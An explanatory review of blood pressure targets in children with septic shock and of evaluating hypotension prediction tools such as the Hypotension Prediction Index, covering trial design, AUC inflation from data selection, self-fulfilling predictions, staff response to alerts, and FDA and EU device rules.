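The gap between normal blood pressure and what staff accept is larger for children than for adults, and there are fewer trials in children. Shah, Kaul and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2025 that compared the 5th and 50th centiles of mean blood pressure as targets in children with septic shock. The Society of Critical Care Medicine cites it on its page *Blood Pressure Goals in Children With Septic Shock*. Joshua Belfer, reviewing a trial of low targets in children with septic shock for other clinicians, concludes that aiming for the low end of normal might be safe and might spare children excess drugs, provided that blood flow looks good and lactate and urine output are improving.

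A much larger British trial, PRESSURE, should give a firmer answer. *Protocolized Evaluation of Permissive Blood Pressure Targets Versus Usual Care (PRESSURE)* (Viola, Broomhall and colleagues, May 2026) sets out its analysis plan. Twenty-one children's units are enrolling ventilated children who receive drugs for low blood pressure. One group gets a mean pressure target just above the fifth centile for age, and the other gets usual care with no set target. The idea is that children may gain more from less treatment than they lose from lower pressure. The researchers count a possible departure from the protocol if a child's pressure stays above the target range for three hours and staff don't reduce the drug.

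The main outcome combines death with time on a ventilator. A child who dies within 30 days scores 31, and a survivor scores the number of days on the ventilator. With 1,900 children, the trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 13 to 11 per cent together with 18 fewer hours of ventilation. Detecting the difference in deaths alone would require about 11,000 children, according to a standard formula.

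A trial of a network's targets would probably need more children than PRESSURE. Suppose it compares a predicted pressure target with an age-based one, and for half the children the two targets are nearly the same. Those children get the same care in both groups, so the average effect halves. The required number of patients grows with the inverse square of the effect, so 1,900 becomes

1,900 × 2² = 7,600

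Researchers could avoid most of this by enrolling only children whose two targets differ by, say, 8 mm Hg or more. Before starting, they could count such children in past records. If they found hardly any, the network's targets could not make much difference to care.

### A warning that reached the market

Carlin, Fronda, Hinrichs and their colleagues tested their recurrent networks on past records without showing predictions to the staff treating the patients, so we can't tell from their studies how staff would have used them. The closest system tested in randomised trials is the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), which the American company Edwards Lifesciences sells to warn of low blood pressure. It is not a recurrent network, and most of its trials took place in operating theatres.

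The Hypotension Prediction Index is meant to predict, 5 to 15 minutes ahead, a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg or less that lasts more than a minute. It uses the shape of the pressure wave from a tube in an artery. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* describes how its developers chose 23 features of the wave from more than 2.6 million candidates. The index ranges from 0 to 100, and the usual threshold for treatment is 85.

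Predictions of hypotension look accurate in most of these studies. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pools seven studies and gives an AUC of 0.89 for warnings 5 to 15 minutes ahead. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* reports 0.94 in 282 patients who were breathing on their own, 242 of them in intensive care. But accuracy was only moderate to low in a study of 20 liver transplant patients.

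### How choosing the data can inflate accuracy

The dispute is over whether the index does much more than an alarm on the current mean pressure. Suppose a plain alarm uses only that pressure, with a lower pressure counting as a higher risk. Four patients who are about to have low pressure have readings of 66, 68, 70 and 73 mm Hg. Six others who will be fine have readings of 67, 69, 71, 74, 80 and 88.

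Of the 24 pairs that match one patient from each group, the alarm ranks 18 correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. Suppose the researchers count a patient as "fine" only if the reading is above 75. Only the patients with readings of 80 and 88 remain in that group, and the alarm ranks all eight remaining pairs correctly. The AUC rises to 1.00 with the same alarm because the researchers have removed the patients who were hard to rank.

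A second problem with training on data like this is that the model learns to copy the current pressure. If that pressure separates the two groups perfectly, the other features of the wave add almost nothing. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* describes this as the problem with HPI, whose developers used information about the outcome to select the training data. In 100 surgical patients, the rank correlation between the index and the mean pressure at the same moment had a magnitude of 0.99, so ranking patients by the index gives almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by pressure. Critics call this the mirror effect.

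The best reply to the criticism that the index is accurate only in selected data is that it also did well in patients who had no part in its development. The study of patients breathing on their own collected its data prospectively and scored every index value, so it didn't pick out the easy cases. A plain alarm on current blood pressure might still do as well, because we would expect it to have a high AUC too.

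A plain alarm also gives more warning than one might think. If it sounds at 72 mm Hg, the time until the pressure reaches 65 is

7 / fall in mm Hg per minute

A mean pressure that falls by about 0.5 to 1.4 mm Hg a minute gives 5 to 15 minutes of warning, as the index is meant to. The index could still do better if the pressure wave changed shape while the mean stayed steady, as it might in a patient who is losing blood slowly. But the index and mean pressure have a correlation of 0.99, so this can't happen often.

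A fair test compares the hypotension prediction index with a blood pressure alarm in the same patients. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) did this in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, measuring the time from alert to event, the share of alerts that were right and the share of events missed. A recurrent network that forecasts low blood pressure should be tested against the same kind of alarm, which is a last-value forecast with a threshold added.

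### What the index did for patients

*The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a trial of 99 adults having moderate- or high-risk operations. Half had standard care, and the other half had treatment as soon as the index reached 85. The outcome was the time-weighted average of low pressure:

(minutes below 65 × average depth below 65) / total minutes

The median was 0.16 mm Hg with the index and 0.50 mm Hg with standard care, and the median difference was 0.28 mm Hg. In a four-hour operation, that difference is equivalent to about seven minutes at 55 mm Hg. The patients with the index also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels.

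*Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pools 11 randomised trials. Patients whose care followed the index had fewer and shorter spells of low blood pressure and received about 230 mL less fluid. There was no significant difference in high blood pressure or in kidney injury, which avoiding low blood pressure is supposed to prevent.

The smaller trials could not have detected an effect on the kidneys. *Year in Review 2025* describes one by Habicher and colleagues, in which 150 patients had lung surgery. Spells of low pressure were fewer and shorter with the index, but 5 of 75 patients had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 on standard care. Eight cases were too few to show a benefit or harm of any plausible size. Still, seven minutes of moderately low pressure may be too little to matter much for most kidneys.

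In most of these trials, the patients with the index also got a treatment protocol, and a doctor with a protocol and an ordinary monitor might do as well. A trial in Giessen, Germany, separates the two effects by randomising patients to usual care, the protocol alone, or the protocol with the index. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* reports less low blood pressure with the combination in major face and jaw surgery. The researchers planned for only 25 patients per group, so the design is more valuable than the result. A trial of a recurrent network should copy this design and add a group with a plain pressure alarm.

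### Predictions that change their own outcome

A forecast of low blood pressure is meant to prompt staff to prevent it. Once they act on the forecast, later readings no longer show whether it was right.

Suppose two hospitals each use a model that puts 100 patients in a high-risk group and 100 in a low-risk group. At the first hospital, staff did not treat patients preventively for low blood pressure before they had the model. They now treat the high-risk group, which halves its risk. At the second, staff used to give everyone a scarce treatment. The model leads them to withhold it from patients with a poor outlook, who were benefiting from it.

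| | High-risk group | Low-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital 1: patients with low pressure** | | | |
| Before the model | 60 | 10 | 0.77 |
| After | 30 | 10 | 0.66 |
| **Hospital 2: deaths** | | | |
| Before the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| After | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

The model's AUC falls in the first hospital, where 30 patients avoid low blood pressure, and rises in the second, where 20 more patients die. Someone who monitored only the AUC would therefore switch off the useful model and keep the deadly one.

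*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model used to guide treatment can harm patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. In its example, a centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with advanced cancer, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients with fast-growing tumours go without it and die sooner, so the model separates the two groups better than before.

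The meaning of a change in AUC depends on whom staff treated before. When staff now treat only patients with a good outlook, a rise in AUC means harm if they used to treat everyone, because only the outcomes of patients who are no longer treated could have changed. The same rise means benefit if they used to treat no one. These rules assume one yes-or-no feature and staff who had treated either everyone or nobody. Real intensive care is more complicated, so a change in AUC is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of harm or benefit.

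Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it, then either staff didn't change anyone's treatment or the change made no difference. In the first hospital, the model still predicts a 60 per cent risk for the high-risk group, but 30 per cent of them have low pressure, and the difference is the benefit of the changed treatment.

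A prediction affects its own measured accuracy most when staff use the predicted value as a treatment target. Suppose a network predicts that a child's mean pressure will settle at 70 mm Hg, when it would have settled at 62 without a change in treatment. The error would have been 8 mm Hg, but if nurses adjust an infusion to keep the pressure within 2 mm Hg of 70, the error drops to 2 or less. The network now looks at least four times as accurate, but the smaller error reflects how closely the nurses followed the prediction. It doesn't show whether the child was better off at 70, with more of the drug.

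Retraining on the new data can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10 per cent, so the patient dies without it. Similar patients die too, and when the hospital retrains the model on its recent patients, the prediction for this group falls to 0. By then ECMO may have improved enough to help them, but the data include no such patients who received it.

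*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even if it changes only how an outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient would have died anyway, the death still follows from their decision, and nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

### How staff respond to advice

A prediction can help a patient only if staff act on it, and experience with the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) suggests that they often don't. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* discusses a pilot trial by Maheshwari and colleagues in which the index did not reduce low blood pressure in 214 surgical patients. Possible reasons included short warning times, a complicated treatment protocol and anaesthetists ignoring the alerts.

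The opposite failure is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as following bad advice, from errors of omission, such as doing nothing because no alert came. The bias gets stronger when a situation is urgent and there is no time to consider anything else, as often happens in intensive care.

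False alarms feed both problems. In the study of patients breathing for themselves, the index at its threshold of 85 caught every event and had a specificity of 0.79, so it wrongly flagged about 21 per cent of the uneventful readings. If low pressure follows 1 reading in 10, then of 1,000 readings

100 true alerts / (100 + 0.21 × 900) = 100 / 289 ≈ 35%

of the alerts are right. If it follows 1 in 20, the figure is 20 per cent. A patient who never has low pressure would trigger about five false alerts in 24 hourly checks. A nurse who responds to each one gives drugs that the patient didn't need, and a nurse who learns to dismiss them will dismiss the real one too.

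There is some evidence of overtreatment. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of major aortic surgery, found that patients monitored with the index spent more of the operation with a mean pressure above 90 and above 100 mm Hg. It also reports that a plain alarm at 72 mm Hg has the same problem with false positives. The pooled trials, which are stronger evidence because they were randomised, found no significant increase in high pressure. A hospital would still be wise to track high pressure as well as low.

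### From silent running to a trial

For a network that has done well on past records, a sensible order would be:

1. **Run it silently.** The network receives the live record and nobody sees its predictions. Live data have faults that a cleaned-up archive hides, such as blood results that arrive late and infusions that nurses chart an hour after starting them. The researchers compare the network with the last value and a plain alarm over the same hours. This is also the last time that its error has a simple meaning, since its predictions haven't yet affected anyone's care.
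2. **Ask the staff.** Still without showing the predictions, researchers ask doctors and nurses for their own forecasts. The cases where staff and network disagree by more than, say, 10 mm Hg are the ones to study. If staff are usually closer there, the display has little to offer.
3. **Show it to a few people.** A small study records who saw each prediction, what they did next and why they ignored it when they did.
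4. **Randomise.** Some units get the network and others don't, and the comparison is of patients' outcomes, such as deaths, days on a ventilator and drug exposure.

Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising groups of staff or whole units. If a nurse sees predictions for one patient and not for the next, what the nurse learns from the first will affect the care of the second. The price is a larger trial, because patients in one unit resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of

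1 + (patients per unit − 1) × correlation within units

If a trial randomizes 20 intensive care units of 100 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes in the same unit is 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 randomized individually. That would be enough to detect a difference in an outcome like hours of low blood pressure, but far too few to detect a difference in deaths.

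Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are also expensive and take years, by which time care may have changed and the model may be out of date. They suggest that using methods like g-computation to predict the outcome under a stated treatment would reduce the feedback problem. Those methods depend on the record containing every reason for a treatment, so they can improve a network before a trial but are a poor substitute for one.

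After a successful trial, the hospital should monitor outcomes and treatment as well as prediction error. It also needs to know how often staff follow the advice, because falling accuracy may mean that treatment is working if they usually follow it, but means that the network is getting worse if they rarely do. It should log every prediction that staff saw, so that anyone who retrains the network can tell which readings the predictions influenced. Comparing outcomes before and after the network was introduced isn't enough, since other things will have changed too. While doctors are unsure that the display helps, the hospital could leave it off in a few randomly chosen units, or in every unit for randomly chosen weeks.

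### What regulators require

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's device rules. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaces a version issued three weeks earlier. It is non-binding, but it gives the agency's reading of the law. Software has to meet all four of these conditions to be exempt:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal, or a pattern from a device that takes measurements.
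- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single test result.
- It gives a health professional recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA would class an early-warning network as a device. One of the agency's examples of a device is software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, for instance from the electronic record, and alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating. The software counts as a device because repeated readings form a pattern and because staff making a time-critical decision have too little time to check the reasoning behind the alert.

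The Los Angeles network, which predicts discharge values, would probably be a device too, though the case is less clear. Nobody needs a discharge value within minutes, and routine vital signs from separate encounters generally don't count as a pattern. But the network uses the whole sequence of a child's vital signs, which is much closer to the FDA's example of a pattern than a single reading is. Even if it weren't a device, its makers would have to explain in plain language what data they trained it on, how well it did in testing and which of this child's inputs were missing, and few clinicians could trace a prediction through its three LSTM layers.

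*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) notes that the January revision moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth, with little practical effect. The FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. A decision based on an hour-ahead blood pressure forecast surely qualifies, but one based on a forecast for tomorrow morning might not.

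The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III, the strictest). Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb when a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. A network that proposes a blood pressure target for a child in shock could therefore be in class III, while the same network used as a reference might be in a lower class.
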